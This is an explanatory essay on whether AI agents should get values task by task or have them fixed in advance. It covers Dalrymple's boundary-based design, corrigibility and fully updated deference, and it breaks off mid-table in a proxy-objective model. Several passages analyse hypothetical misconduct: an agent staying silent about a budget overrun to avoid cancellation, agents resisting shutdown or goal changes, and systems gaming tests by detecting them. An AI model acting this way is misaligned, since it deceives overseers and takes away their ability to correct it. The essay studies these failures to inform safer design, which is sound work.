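# Supplying values to AI task by task or specifying them fully in advance

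## Adding goals to an AI that respects boundaries

People who build AI systems have to tell them what to do and what to leave alone. In up-front specification, designers state an objective before the system acts, intending it to be right for every situation the system will meet. In task-by-task input, people give instructions, approvals and corrections for one bounded task at a time. The difference matters most for AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own (placing orders, sending messages, running software), because an agent with a wrong objective can do a lot before anyone checks the result.

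Some safety researchers have proposed that designers fix in advance a short set of prohibitions that hold whatever the agent is doing, and that people then add useful tasks. Other researchers doubt that the two parts stay separate, because useful tasks may require everything that the short set let designers leave out.

### Boundaries and the floor

The prohibitions mostly concern boundaries. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, developed the idea in a series of posts that begins with game theory and builds up to the topic of human extinction. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, describes a boundary as a layer that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its surroundings. His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence, a network firewall and a national border. He means something more objective than a social convention, though conventions do protect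 boundaries. For example, an employee who wants to hug his boss asks first, which is the accepted way to cross the boundary.

Critch came to the idea of boundaries through a gap in bargaining theory. Standard models of negotiation assume that each side has a fallback of fixed value if talks fail. In practice the fallback stays fixed only if something protects it, as a home protects a person who walks out of a meeting without a deal. He then applied this idea to AI, where the danger of extinction is largely the danger that the boundaries around bodies, minds, territories and computer networks will fail. For safety purposes, a boundary is the line between a person or group and the rest of the world, which others may not cross without consent. An AI's floor is the set of boundary constraints it must satisfy whatever its task.

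David Dalrymple, a software engineer who publishes as davidad, made boundaries part of a full design in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022). People and AI tools would first build a world-model, a formal description of the world's behavior that humans can check. They would state what must not happen in the same formal language. An AI would then search for a plan, and a separate, trusted program would verify mathematically that the plan meets the constraints before anyone carried it out.

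The design rests on what Dalrymple calls the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means concerning what is required or forbidden). The hypothesis is that there is a set of constraints, simple enough for people to understand, that would very probably keep an AI from destroying humanity if it met them all. His formal version gives each finite history of the world τ a set of scores f₁(τ), …, fₙ(τ), each of which is zero at best and negative to the extent that something has gone wrong. The hypothesis is then that humanity very probably survives if every fᵢ(τ) is close to zero, and that holding every fᵢ(τ) at zero is feasible with technology within reach of science. Dalrymple thought these scores would most likely measure boundary violations.

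Dalrymple uses an analogy to explain why the constraints might be much simpler than the whole of ethics. According to *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), which Dalrymple proofread, a person who understands nothing about music can still be confident of protecting their hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. The analogy also shows the limit of the claim, since a safe volume doesn't make a concert good. Kolly and Segerie present Dalrymple as optimistic about constraints that keep people safe for a few weeks until something better is ready, and they warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky. The 2022 post, however, had suggested that the founders might let the top-level system run for decades.

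Even a floor made only of boundaries requires some value judgements. *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (Lakin and davidad, 2024) discusses a surgeon who cuts a patient open to remove a tumour. Without an account of consent, an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop the operation. A comment under the dialogue raises harder questions, such as when a fetus acquires its own boundary, whether euthanasia always violates one, and how much of a toxin (a little ethanol, or the carbon dioxide in one's breath) a person may expose another to before crossing one. Biology rules out some answers, and people choose among the rest. These choices are few compared with everything people care about, which is the reason for starting with a floor.

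### What the floor leaves undone

An agent that does nothing crosses no boundaries, so a useful AI needs more than a rule to respect them. Dalrymple acknowledged this early on. He wrote most of an annex to Kolly and Segerie's explanation, where he uses cancer as an example. He formalizes a boundary as a Markov blanket, the set of variables through which the inside and outside of a system influence each other. Violence and pandemics come through a person's blanket from outside, so an AI that guards boundaries can work against them, but cancer grows inside. Dalrymple concluded that his design would probably not be able to keep people from dying of cancer, because intervening would itself conflict with preserving the boundary.

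Allowing for consent only partly solves the problem. Dalrymple told Lakin that Critch's larger idea of boundary protocols, rules for crossing boundaries by agreement, would be strictly better than his own version, but that he did not yet see how to work out the mathematics. Even if someone worked it out, a patient's consent would lift the prohibition on surgery without giving the system a reason to operate. For that, the system needs a positive goal, something to bring about beyond not crossing boundaries.

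The same holds for goods that lie outside everyone's boundary. Lakin told Dalrymple that protecting boundaries would not cover all of safety, and that clean water, clean air and a manageably small set of other things would need their own specification. Dalrymple agreed. In the answers to expected questions that he added beneath his 2022 post, he had already written that the formal property he hoped to find would guarantee a minimum of good things as well as limit the bad ones, for example by ensuring that everyone keeps the resources for at least their previous standard of living. His constraints therefore included a positive goal from the beginning. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* also includes one in its definition of success, counting the problem as solved only if people avoid a takeover by AI and keep access to most of the benefits.

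In *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023), Dalrymple proposes to specify the absence of catastrophe and "maybe a handful of bounded constructive tasks like supplying clean water". People would keep the most capable systems in a box and let out only plans that solve a bounded task over a finite period and verifiably respect human boundaries. Each system would also run on a shutdown timer. Kolly and Segerie describe a reward that turns negative if an agent keeps running past its time limit, which would be perhaps a minute for agents doing narrow jobs and a week for the system that directs them. When the time runs out, people can change course. The timer is meant to avoid the harder problem of making an AI corrigible, meaning disposed to accept correction, including changes to its goals and shutdown.

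Nobody has built this design. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded a £59 million programme around it, but *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025) explains that the programme dropped the specialised AI systems it had planned because frontier models improved faster than Dalrymple, the design's author, had expected. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, Nora Ammann now directs the programme, Dalrymple advises it, and the work centres on tools for mathematical verification and on cybersecurity. Dalrymple's plan is still the clearest proposal for adding tasks to a fixed set of prohibitions, and the argument over it applies to any agent that works under such prohibitions and takes its tasks from people.

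### Why a full list of values is hard to write

An alternative to piecemeal tasks is to write down everything people value and have the AI pursue that. Researchers call the difficulty of doing this the value-specification problem. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey that takes its list of problems from Dalrymple's, describes human values as complex, dependent on context and hard to state formally, and warns that small errors in stating them could lead to catastrophe. It counts 24 research agendas that address this problem and 6 that address corrigibility.

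A hypothetical hospital group uses an AI agent to buy supplies, book patients and schedule staff. The agent has sensible boundaries: no treatment without consent, no opening of records without permission, and no contracts in the name of someone who has not agreed. The managers now want to give it a positive goal and choose "cut waiting times", measured as the average number of days from referral to first appointment.

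That measure is a proxy that captures only part of what people want. The agent can improve it without crossing any boundary by booking very short first appointments at which nothing happens, or by filling the diary with simple cases while complicated ones wait. The managers can refine the proxy by adding clinical urgency, appointment length, travel distance and the rest that nurses need between shifts, but they have to weigh each addition against the others. With 10 considerations there are 45 pairs that can conflict, and with 30 there are 435. The weights can also change, for example in a flu season. An agent that pushes hard on the stated measure will tend to sacrifice whatever the managers leave out, because nothing in the objective protects it. A theorem on incomplete goals gives conditions under which the objective itself puts no limit on that loss.

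Writing the list formally, so that a machine can check it, makes it harder for people to read. Beneath the 2022 post, Dalrymple answered the objection that people are bad at evaluating formal statements even a few hundred lines long. He replied that the right concepts might be surprisingly compact, that AI assistants could help, and that Google's billions of lines of code are reliable because at least three people have reviewed every line. The comparison with code is weaker than it looks because engineers can run a program and see it fail, whereas a mistake in a statement of values may become apparent only after a powerful system has acted on it. Dalrymple's design partly substitutes for such testing by using AI tools to generate imagined histories in which the stated constraints hold but people would still be unhappy with the outcome.

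Dalrymple is among those who say language models have changed this problem. In *Is there a natural abstraction of good?*, a dialogue with Gabriel Alfour, he argues that the most efficient route to strategic ability turns out to involve learning nearly all human concepts, which makes alignment much easier than he had thought. Alfour holds that neither humans nor language models have yet discovered what it means to be good. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, an interview by Vals, Dalrymple says he now finds it unlikely that scaled-up language models would kill everyone.

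If Dalrymple is right, a present-day agent already understands that the managers did not mean an empty appointment, and much of the list need never be written. But part of the problem would remain, because people's wishes can conflict. When the cardiology and maternity wards both want the same six nurses on Saturday night, even a perfect understanding of what each ward wants does not determine which ward should get them.

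### The dispute over task-by-task input

Dalrymple concedes that respecting boundaries is only a floor, and that a system also needs positive goals if it is to do any good. Critics reply that positive goals require values. To supply clean water, a system has to settle how clean the water should be, who gets it first, what it may cost, and how much digging through other people's fields is acceptable. They argue that the designer therefore still has to write down everything people value, which the approach was meant to avoid.

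Some critics think the trouble begins with the boundaries themselves. A commenter on Dalrymple's 2023 list argued that ruling out AI-powered persuasion that leaves everyone effectively insane is "values-complete", meaning that it requires a complete account of human values, since otherwise nobody can check whether an argument is leading people towards something wrong. Dalrymple answered that the boxed system would never make arguments about right and wrong; people would have those arguments among themselves while drafting the specification, with assistants no smarter than they are. He added that a penalty on changing the world too much would steer plans away from propaganda. The commenter then asked how he would define "too much", given that any useful action has countless distant effects. Another reader, who admitted to not answering this directly, suggested that short time limits make it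 less likely that a plan works by altering people's preferences. That is a reason for hope, but it doesn't define "too much".

Proponents have a stronger reply about positive goals, which is that people can supply values with each task instead of writing them down in advance. Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* recommends arrangements of this kind, in which humans give guidance and delegate planning and execution to AI systems, and claims that they provide a "relatively fault-tolerant context". Instead of telling the agent to "cut waiting times", the hospital manager would ask for forty extra hernia appointments in two named clinics by the end of March, within a fixed budget. If the agent proposed a schedule with all the extra sessions on Friday evenings, the manager would point this out and approve a second version.

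The agent had to learn very little of the manager's outlook for this to work. Researchers call this narrow value learning, in which an AI learns just enough to do a given job well, as opposed to ambitious value learning, which aims at everything people value. The manager also judged a concrete schedule, which is easier than judging a formula, and the worst outcome was a bad set of appointments in two clinics, which somebody could rebook. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that matching human intentions is not enough for safety and that preserving people's long-term agency may be a more reliable standard. Their concern applies even when every task goes well. Managers who approved schedules for five years might be satisfied with each one but lose the ability to make a schedule themselves.

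The critics next answer that the agent needs two kinds of rule that don't come with any particular request. A ranking rule settles which task, person or consideration wins when they conflict, as when two wards ask for the same nurses. A bounding rule limits how far the agent may go, or how much it may change, in pursuing a task such as "cut waiting times", which has no natural stopping point. Both rules apply to all tasks, so somebody has to specify them before the first task begins.

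Dalrymple's list has both kinds. To bound a task, he scores the whole course of events instead of the end state, so that a good outcome does not justify every way of reaching it. He caps the required probability of success at a level such as 98%, because in an uncertain world a system can always become slightly more certain of success by gaining more power. He also penalises departure from a status quo in which no powerful AI acts. This penalty could give a system an incentive to hold people still so that the world matches the forecast, and he tries to remove that incentive by making the world-model deeply uncertain about what humans will do. Each rule fixes a fault that a simpler version would have in every task.

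Dalrymple's ranking rule is a bargain among all the people with a stake. It uses the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the outcome with the largest product of everyone's gains over what they would get if talks failed. For that fallback he proposes a random dictator, meaning one participant is drawn by lot and decides alone. A second commenter objected that a few fanatics could dominate such a bargain. If ten people in a million would use a powerful AI to hurt everybody else as badly as possible, the chance of drawing one of them is 1 in 100,000. If that harm is a million times worse than an ordinary loss, everybody else faces an expected loss equal to ten ordinary losses (10⁻⁵ × 10⁶), and they will give up a good deal to avoid the draw. The hospital has a milder version of the same problem. If the fallback lets one ward, drawn by lot, take all the nurses it wants, the ward whose wishes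 would most harm the others gains the most leverage in every roster the agent draws up.

Proponents can accept all of this. Ammann (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, the current thesis of the ARIA programme, acknowledges that specifications embody choices about acceptable risk and trade-offs between competing preferences, and asks how those choices can be legitimate in the eyes of the people affected. Proponents argue that standing rules are few enough for people to read, debate and revise, as Dalrymple hoped when he proposed that humans check the specification and leave the complicated plan to a machine. Critics argue that because these few rules affect everything, a fault in them does damage in many places before anyone knows where to look. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither establishes how much damage a faulty rule does in practice or how soon people find it.

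### Two questions that evidence could answer

Error locality is the degree to which a mistake's harm stays within the task where it was made and can be undone. If an agent orders 5,000 boxes of gloves instead of 500, the error is highly local, because it affects one invoice and can be fixed with one return. The error is much less local if the ranking rule counts a patient as "waiting" only once a clerk has confirmed the referral. Every clinic in the group then favours patients whose paperwork moves quickly, and some of the people passed over become too ill for the treatment they were waiting for, even though each booking looks reasonable. Researchers can measure the difference by planting a known fault in one instruction and a comparable fault in a standing rule, counting the tasks that go wrong in each case before the fault is corrected, and recording how much of the harm is still reversible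 by then.

Correction capacity is the number of mistakes that people can notice, understand and reverse in a given time. Suppose that the hospital agent takes 2,000 actions a day and gets 1 in 100 wrong, and that the staff can correct 15 of the resulting 20 errors. Five errors a day remain uncorrected, which adds up to 150 after a month. If the group doubles the agent's work and its accuracy stays the same, the daily surplus rises from 5 to 25. Ammann's programme aims to let a small human team steer and audit a much larger fleet of agents. Its success depends on whether better tools can increase the number of errors people correct as fast as the agents increase the number of actions. Researchers can test reviewers' correction capacity directly by planting errors and increasing the volume of work.

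The harm from a mistake grows with the correction delay, the time between the mistake and the change that stops it recurring. If the faulty definition of "waiting" produces 20 wrong bookings a day and takes ten days to trace, 200 patients will have had the wrong place in the queue before the managers fix the one line responsible. A faster agent would make more of those bookings in the same ten days.

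## What people supply with each task and what must be settled beforehand

The managers' faulty definition of "waiting" misplaced 200 patients, although none of their instructions were bad. The definition applied to every booking, but nobody had supplied it with any of them. Researchers argued about errors of this kind long before they could test anything. Proponents of task-by-task input start from the premise that an AI can be useful to someone while knowing very little about them.

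### Learning what someone is doing now

*Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an Arbital essay by AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, compares how much an AI might learn about what a person wants. At the ambitious end, it learns the person's very long-term wishes well enough to keep pursuing them if the person died tomorrow. It may spend months or years taking steps the person would never have chosen, if it expects them to better serve the person's deeper wishes. At the narrow end, it learns, for example, that the person is trying to book an appointment for Tuesday and would rather not inconvenience anyone. It may correct only what the person would recognise as a mistake.

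Ambitious learning is much harder because it has to settle questions that an agent booking hernia appointments can leave open. It requires an account of people's preferences where they are unsure and contradict themselves, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's. It must also cover population ethics (questions about how many people there should be, and of what kind) and technologies that nobody has foreseen. Christiano doubts that there is a single fact about "what I want" in many of these cases, and he doesn't know how to solve the problem even with unlimited computing power.

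Christiano himself raises the main worry about the narrow approach. A clever enough machine will make far better long-term plans than people can, people will want to use those plans, and it isn't clear that a machine can provide them by learning only people's present subgoals. His answer is that some of people's present goals are very general, such as staying in control of the AI systems they use, gaining resources, and better understanding what they want. An AI could pursue these goals with all its ingenuity while people kept control of the results. It could also help people deliberate by catching errors they would admit to, without taking a view on what they should conclude. He concedes that "at the moment we don't understand the relationship very well" between narrow learning and the control of very capable systems.

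His defence requires the AI to have a robust understanding of "meaningful control" in every task, and no task supplies that understanding. He thinks the AI could learn the concept without judging the cases on which people's intuitions conflict, and could keep asking its users as circumstances change. This concept covers far less than everything people value, but designers have to get it right before the rest of the arrangement works.

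Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, defines narrow value learning as getting a system to behave as people want within some domain, without expecting it to cope with very different circumstances. He explains the need for continuing input with the example of a car driving from San Francisco to Los Angeles. If the car had no sensors, a programmer could in principle compute every turn of the wheel beforehand, but small errors about wind, traffic and friction would add up until the car left the road. A car with sensors only has to detect that it is drifting and steer back. For some systems, engineers can prove that feedback will reach the goal despite any disturbance below a known size, while almost any fixed plan would fail under some disturbance. Shah compares the disturbances to changes in what people want as their world changes. He adds that the comparison is imperfect because the driver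 knows the destination, whereas people often don't know what they ultimately want, so someone also has to look after the process by which they find out.

The philosopher Karl Popper made a similar case about politics in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He favored "piecemeal" social engineering, which tackles the most urgent evils one at a time, over "utopian" engineering, which works towards a blueprint of the ideal society. When a small reform fails, the damage is limited and reformers can learn from it, but after a wholesale reconstruction nobody can tell which measure caused which result. Popper assumed a democracy in which citizens can dismiss a government without bloodshed, and users of an AI can't take a similar power for granted.

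Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, also favours limited tasks. His *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016) describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with broad abilities at or above the human level) that carries out its users' short-term goals and does no long-term planning of its own. His sample task is to paint all cars pink without turning everything the system could ever reach into pink cars. Such a system can question its users before and during the work, and it can finish each task with limited effort. Yudkowsky adds in *Limited AGI* that designers can then try to keep a dangerous search from running at all, which is easier than ensuring that it returns the right answer.

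Yudkowsky still expects the problem to be extremely hard. He advises people to think first about an AI that acts on its own for the long run, list everything that could go wrong with it, and only then check which of those problems a task-directed design removes. Someone who starts from tasks may never notice the problems that remain.

### Gaps in a contract

Economists and lawyers have studied incomplete instructions for decades, because employers and customers often give them. A complete contingent contract would state what the hired party receives for every action in every possible circumstance, which would align that party's interests perfectly with the hirer's. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give several reasons why nobody manages to write one. People can't think of every circumstance, drafting takes time and money, and courts can't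 verify some of the facts that matter. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. They argue that AI designers are in the same position. They call a mismatch between the reward function (the formula that scores an AI's behaviour) and what people value "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and argue that designers should plan for it.

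People leave some gaps in contracts on purpose. If the parties expect to learn more, they may sign a short contract and renegotiate later, or let a court fill in the missing terms when it has better information than they had. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this to an AI designer's choice between specifying a fuller reward now and deciding after more experience. This is a good practical argument for task-by-task input. A hospital manager who doesn't know in October how bad the flu season will be has good reason to wait before deciding who gets the beds in January.

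However, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's best-known example makes the proponents' case harder. An employer pays a woman for each box she carries across a room. When a vase turns up in her path, she walks round it, although her contract doesn't mention vases. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over. The woman knows what other people would blame or penalise her for, and this knowledge supplies the missing term. She would also know that the vase matters less if, for instance, the boxes held equipment that trauma patients needed at once, and more if the patients considered the vase sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that building one community's norms into an AI would be as hopeless as writing a complete contract. They want the AI to be able to read the norms of whatever community it works in.

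On this account, the woman fills the gap with a general ability that she brings to every job. The employer's next instruction would come too late to save the vase. An AI with a distorted version of that ability would misjudge vases, patient records and staff rest breaks.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also doubt that tasks separate cleanly. Someone who sends a robot for coffee thinks of this as one task, but has also asked it to avoid hurting anyone in the break room. They draw on work by economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that a strong reward for the part of a job that people can measure pulls effort away from the part they can't. This is a reason to pay teachers a fixed salary instead of by test scores. A request for forty hernia appointments can similarly lower the quality of consultations that nobody is counting.

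### Rules that no single task supplies

The request for forty appointments also omits several things the agent needs to know, starting with whose instructions count. Suppose the agent takes orders only from people on the staff list of 1 January, and the group appoints a new medical director in February. The agent will ignore all her instructions, including any attempt to correct the problem, so somebody already on the list has to step in. Including the wrong person is worse, because if a supplier's sales manager is on the list by accident, the agent will follow his orders and may let him countermand other people's corrections. Contract theorists have long held that someone must have the authority to decide whatever a contract leaves open, and that this authority should go to the party whose unwritten decisions have the greater effect on the joint result. For an AI, somebody has to assign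 that authority before the first gap appears. Yudkowsky adds that the users of a task-directed AI face the temptation to misuse it with every new task, whereas the builders of an autonomous system face it mainly while they are building.

A faulty ranking rule causes harm only when tasks conflict. Suppose the latest request takes precedence. When cardiology and maternity want the same six nurses on Saturday night, the ward that asks last gets them. The duty manager can overrule the agent for that night's roster, but the wards learn to send their requests late and the same thing happens the next weekend, so someone has to change the rule itself. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recall a result from welfare economics that no coherent measure of social welfare can rest only on individuals' assessments of their own benefit, so people have to make a collective judgement as well.

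Harm from side effects can build up even when no task goes wrong. Suppose the agent may move up to five other bookings for any one task. A clerk can easily put five bookings back, but 300 tasks a month could displace 1,500 without breaking the limit. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, describes the same difficulty with risks to life. He proposes AI systems with absolute prohibitions, but has them ignore expected violations small enough to round to zero, because otherwise they could not act at all. He notes that an agent could then split an act that would certainly kill someone into many acts that each carry a small risk. Each of 100 separate steps with a 1% chance of a death might pass, yet the chance of at least one death would be 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). His remedy is to allow the agent less risk the more it has already taken. Instructions for single tasks are therefore not enough, and somebody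 has to keep a running total across all the agent's tasks.

A system's internal processes must also be bounded. Yudkowsky warns that gaining more capability is useful for almost any purpose, so designers would have to prevent it "all over the place". Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* discusses an enchanted broomstick with a goal it can satisfy completely, after which further effort gains it nothing. Even then, the whole system is not bounded if some subprocess keeps trying to improve its use of memory as far as possible.

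Proponents often answer such cases by having the agent stop and ask. This works only if the agent recognises when to ask, and the rule for recognising that is also a standing rule. If the hospital agent asks only about decisions that cost more than £500, it will not ask about an £80 sedation that is dangerous for one frail patient. The manager never hears of the decision, so she does not correct it. A fault in this rule therefore hides other faults in every task. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow a distinction from economics between formal authority (the right to decide) and real authority (the practical ability to decide, which depends on information). Here the manager keeps formal authority but loses real authority. They also consider treating an AI's willingness to ask as a sign that its goals match people's, but they recognise that a strategic system could defeat the test by asking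 often about matters on which it agrees with people and acting without asking on the rest.

The floor needs definitions of this kind too. If the agent reads the consent form that patients sign on admission as permission for any later use of their records, it will violate the boundary of every patient it deals with while its log shows perfect compliance. A later instruction can narrow the definition, but it can't undo disclosures already made to insurers. Barrington notes that a badly worded prohibition can also push a system towards something just as bad, and gives the example of an AI that may not kill and so makes people so miserable that they kill themselves.

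In the roster and booking cases, an instruction fixes the individual result, and someone then has to notice the pattern and change the rule. Mistakes in the rules about whom to obey and when to ask are more serious, because corrections reach the agent through those rules. A group that can carefully test only two of its standing rules should test these.

### Rough defaults

Proponents of supplying values task by task can accept that errors in a standing rule affect every task and still deny that people must write down all their values first. A rule can be very crude if it leaves hard cases to people. For example, "If two wards want the same staff, ask the duty manager" contains no weights. Managers can also review the rule every month, as parties to a short contract plan to renegotiate it. At first, the rule only has to err in a direction people can tolerate.

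The example of human employees gives the reply some support. An agency nurse can work well on a ward without knowing what its managers think about population ethics. Critics answer that she can interpret vague instructions because she shares a human understanding of what hurts and offends people, which nobody can assume an AI has. This objection is now weaker if Dalrymple is right that language models have learned nearly all human concepts, but a system can understand what people mean and still do something else.

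Barrington shows why some rules need little precision. Suppose people put the chance that they would ever want an AI to kill millions of innocent people at 1 in 10 million, and the chance that its goals have gone wrong at 1 in 100. If the AI then sets out to kill millions, the odds are about 100,000 to 1 that its goals are wrong. The figures are illustrative, and the argument depends only on a large gap between the two chances. A prohibition will therefore almost always improve the AI's behaviour, and people can see this without working out the rest of ethics. But the argument covers only acts that people are already nearly certain about, so it doesn't help with the case of the nurses on Saturday night.

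Handing the hard cases to people also takes up their time. If one in fifty of the hospital agent's 2,000 daily actions involves a conflict, it asks the duty manager forty questions a day. At six minutes each, the answers take four hours. If the group doubles the agent's work, they take eight, and the manager will either approve things without reading them or tell the agent to ask less. A crude rule takes little effort to write because it leaves the hard cases for people to decide later, and nobody can tell how much of their time this will take without trying it.

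### An agent with reasons to resist

Critics reply that, whatever the workload, people can revise rules only if the AI lets them. Suppose the agent chooses whatever makes it most likely that the forty appointments take place by the end of March, and it discovers that the budget will overrun. Telling the manager would lower the chance of success from 95% to 50%, because she might cancel the scheme. The agent therefore has a reason to stay silent, even though its goal is small and harmless. Dalrymple's cap on the required probability of success removes the incentive to push for 99% but not the incentive to avoid 50%.

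An AI that learns its goal from people may still resist changes to that goal. Shah points out that the simplest narrow learner keeps updating an estimate of what people want and acts on the current version. Judged by that version, any later change is a loss, so a plan that disables the learning would score well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make a similar point from contract theory. A robot that predicts that its designer will rewrite its reward may withhold information to keep the present one. In business, a party that wants to change a contract often has to buy the other party out, at a price determined by the original terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers should write the first reward with its replacement in mind.

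The critics think corrigibility is missing. Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley, where Hadfield-Menell worked, proposed to get something close to it by making the AI uncertain about what people want. An agent that is unsure of its goal has a reason to welcome a manager's intervention, because it can learn from it. Researchers at Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raised an objection they call "fully updated deference".

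A numerical example illustrates the objection. Suppose an agent believes that people want one of three incompatible things, each equally likely. If it acts immediately on a guess, it achieves 100 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, an average of 33. If it lets people switch it off, they achieve 60, because they know what they want but are less capable. If these were the only options, it should let them. But if it can also stay on, watch people until it knows which of the three they want, and then achieve 95, it does worse by its own standards if it lets them switch it off. A capable agent can foresee this, so it has a reason to resist being switched off before it has learned anything.

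This is fine if the agent ends up with the right answer, but what people really want may not be among the three. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the danger with an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is unsure about the colour, so it will accept corrections about it, but it doesn't consider that people may not want the paperclips.

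Defenders of the uncertainty approach reply that the starting assumptions are at fault. If the AI gives some weight to what people really want, and reasons well, then by the time it refuses to be switched off it is right to refuse, since it would serve people's goals better than they could. This is a fair reply, but it requires the designer to write down a range of possible goals and a method of interpreting people's behaviour that together lead the AI to the truth, which is an indirect form of up-front specification. Other defenders say that a system will defer while it still has much to learn, and that this period may last long enough to be useful. They may be right, but that depends on how fast the system learns and how well researchers' models of human preferences keep up with it.

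Christiano's answer is better. People have a present preference that the agent remain correctable, and a narrow learner can learn this just as it learns the preference about Tuesday. The agent becomes easier to correct as it becomes certain of this preference, so the objection about uncertainty running out doesn't apply. Barrington instead makes corrigibility a duty. His agent may prefer that nobody press the off switch, but it has absolute duties to comply and not to interfere. He accepts that the agent would be motivated to find loopholes, and that designers would have to specify the duties precisely and successfully train the agent to follow them.

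Potham and Harms (2025) go furthest toward task-by-task input. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, they argue that existing approaches struggle with the complexity of specifying values and fail to deal with power-seeking, and they propose making corrigibility the AI's only goal. Max Harms, who works at MIRI, told Wilbin in an interview that other researchers had treated corrigibility as a constraint on some further goal, such as making the world good, and that this goal gave the AI reasons to undermine the constraint. Under his proposal, every positive goal comes from people, instruction by instruction. The proposal still depends on two standing rules, for which designers must settle who the AI's principal is (the person or group it serves) and what counts as manipulating that principal. Unlike Christiano, Harms doesn't expect corrigibility to emerge by itself from training an AI to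 satisfy people's immediate preferences. He told Wilbin that essentially nobody had tested his idea, and that there were no benchmarks or training runs.

### Whether near misses correct themselves

Proponents also argue that an AI could help correct errors in its standing rules. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes Christiano, who contrasts two kinds of imperfect AI. One has a slightly distorted copy of its overseer's preferences and will tend to build successors with the same distortion. The other is imperfectly corrigible, but it knows that its overseer would like the imperfections removed, so it helps to remove them. If this is right, designers only need to make the AI approximately corrigible, and errors in the rules about correction shrink with use. Researchers call the region in which this happens a basin of attraction.

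Jeremy Gillen disputed this in December 2025, in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*. He expects engineers to fix every fault that shows up in tests while the dangerous ones remain. He compares them to a shipbuilder who can test on a lake as often as he likes but has to promise that the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests will reveal leaks and drag, but to prepare for the storm the builder needs a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. In Gillen's analogy, the storm stands for the point when an AI has helped to run ten large research projects, improved itself and thought hard about its own motives. Engineers can also train a visible fault away without learning whether they removed the cause or only the symptom.

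Gillen agrees that every repaired fault improves the odds, but he thinks the gains level off quickly. Some researchers propose making each change slowly and testing throughout. He replies that a system as able as a human researcher may know when it is being tested, in which case it can easily pass. He concludes that this path is "near guaranteed to fail". He bases this on imagined designs for an intelligent system and his gut estimates of how many undetectable faults each could have. He admits that someone looking for flaws may overestimate how likely they are, and that his understanding of future systems has gaps.

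The estimate is therefore much weaker than the argument about lakes and oceans, which has persuaded some of its opponents. Seth Herd, who had argued that making an AI follow instructions is easier than giving it the right values, now agrees that there isn't much of a basin, though he still expects real help from systems of roughly human ability. Harms concedes that the large design changes in his own process could knock a system out of the basin. A booking agent that never redesigns itself faces a much smaller gap between test and use, perhaps no wider than the one between October and the flu season. Gillen's objection is strongest for systems that would have the largest effects if they followed a wrong rule.

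### What argument alone can settle

Part of the critics' case doesn't depend on experiments. An instruction can't establish the rule that makes it count as an instruction, so before its first task a system must have some answer about whom to obey and some disposition to accept changes. Any fault in that answer affects every later task, including the task of fixing it. Fully updated deference is also an argument against any design in which the AI accepts correction only because it is unsure of its goal.

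The stronger claim, that adding positive goals forces designers to write down everything people value, does not follow. Designers can use crude rules that refer hard cases to people, as long as the people have time to answer and the agent does what they tell it. Whether those conditions hold is an empirical question. Managers who change a bad ranking rule after two Saturdays lose very little by having started with it. But those who take a year to notice the problem, or whose agent has learned to keep the pattern out of its reports, might have done better to spend longer on the rule at the start.

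## Models of a goal fixed once and a goal revised as work proceeds

Formal models let researchers work out exactly how much harm a bad rule does while it stays in force, though only in a simplified world. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) compare leaving a robot's incomplete goal unchanged with revising it as the robot works. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate how much information a goal must contain before people can safely leave it unchanged.

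### An incomplete goal in a world with limits

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), each measuring an attribute that a person values. The person's utility, U(s), rises with every attribute. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 represents limited resources. C also rises with every attribute, so the attributes cannot all increase without limit. Each attribute i has a lowest possible value, bᵢ.

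The person can change the world only through the robot and can't describe all L attributes to it, so they give it a proxy that depends on J of them, where J is smaller than L. The robot then changes the world gradually, within the resource limit, until the proxy is as high as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing more about how the robot works, so their main result holds for any method of optimisation.

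One example is a system that decides which posts people see. The designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100 because users have limited attention and the interface has limited space. The designers tell the system to raise revenue and engagement, but leave out diversity, which is costly to measure, and well-being, which is extremely hard to measure.

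Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0 and that the feed starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), in the order just given. The squares add up to 100, so no resources are left, and utility is 16. If the system raises revenue and engagement by equal amounts, diversity and well-being have to fall.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.00 | 16.0 |
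| 2 | 6.78 | 17.6 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 18.8 |
| 4 | 5.83 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 20.0 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 19.5 |
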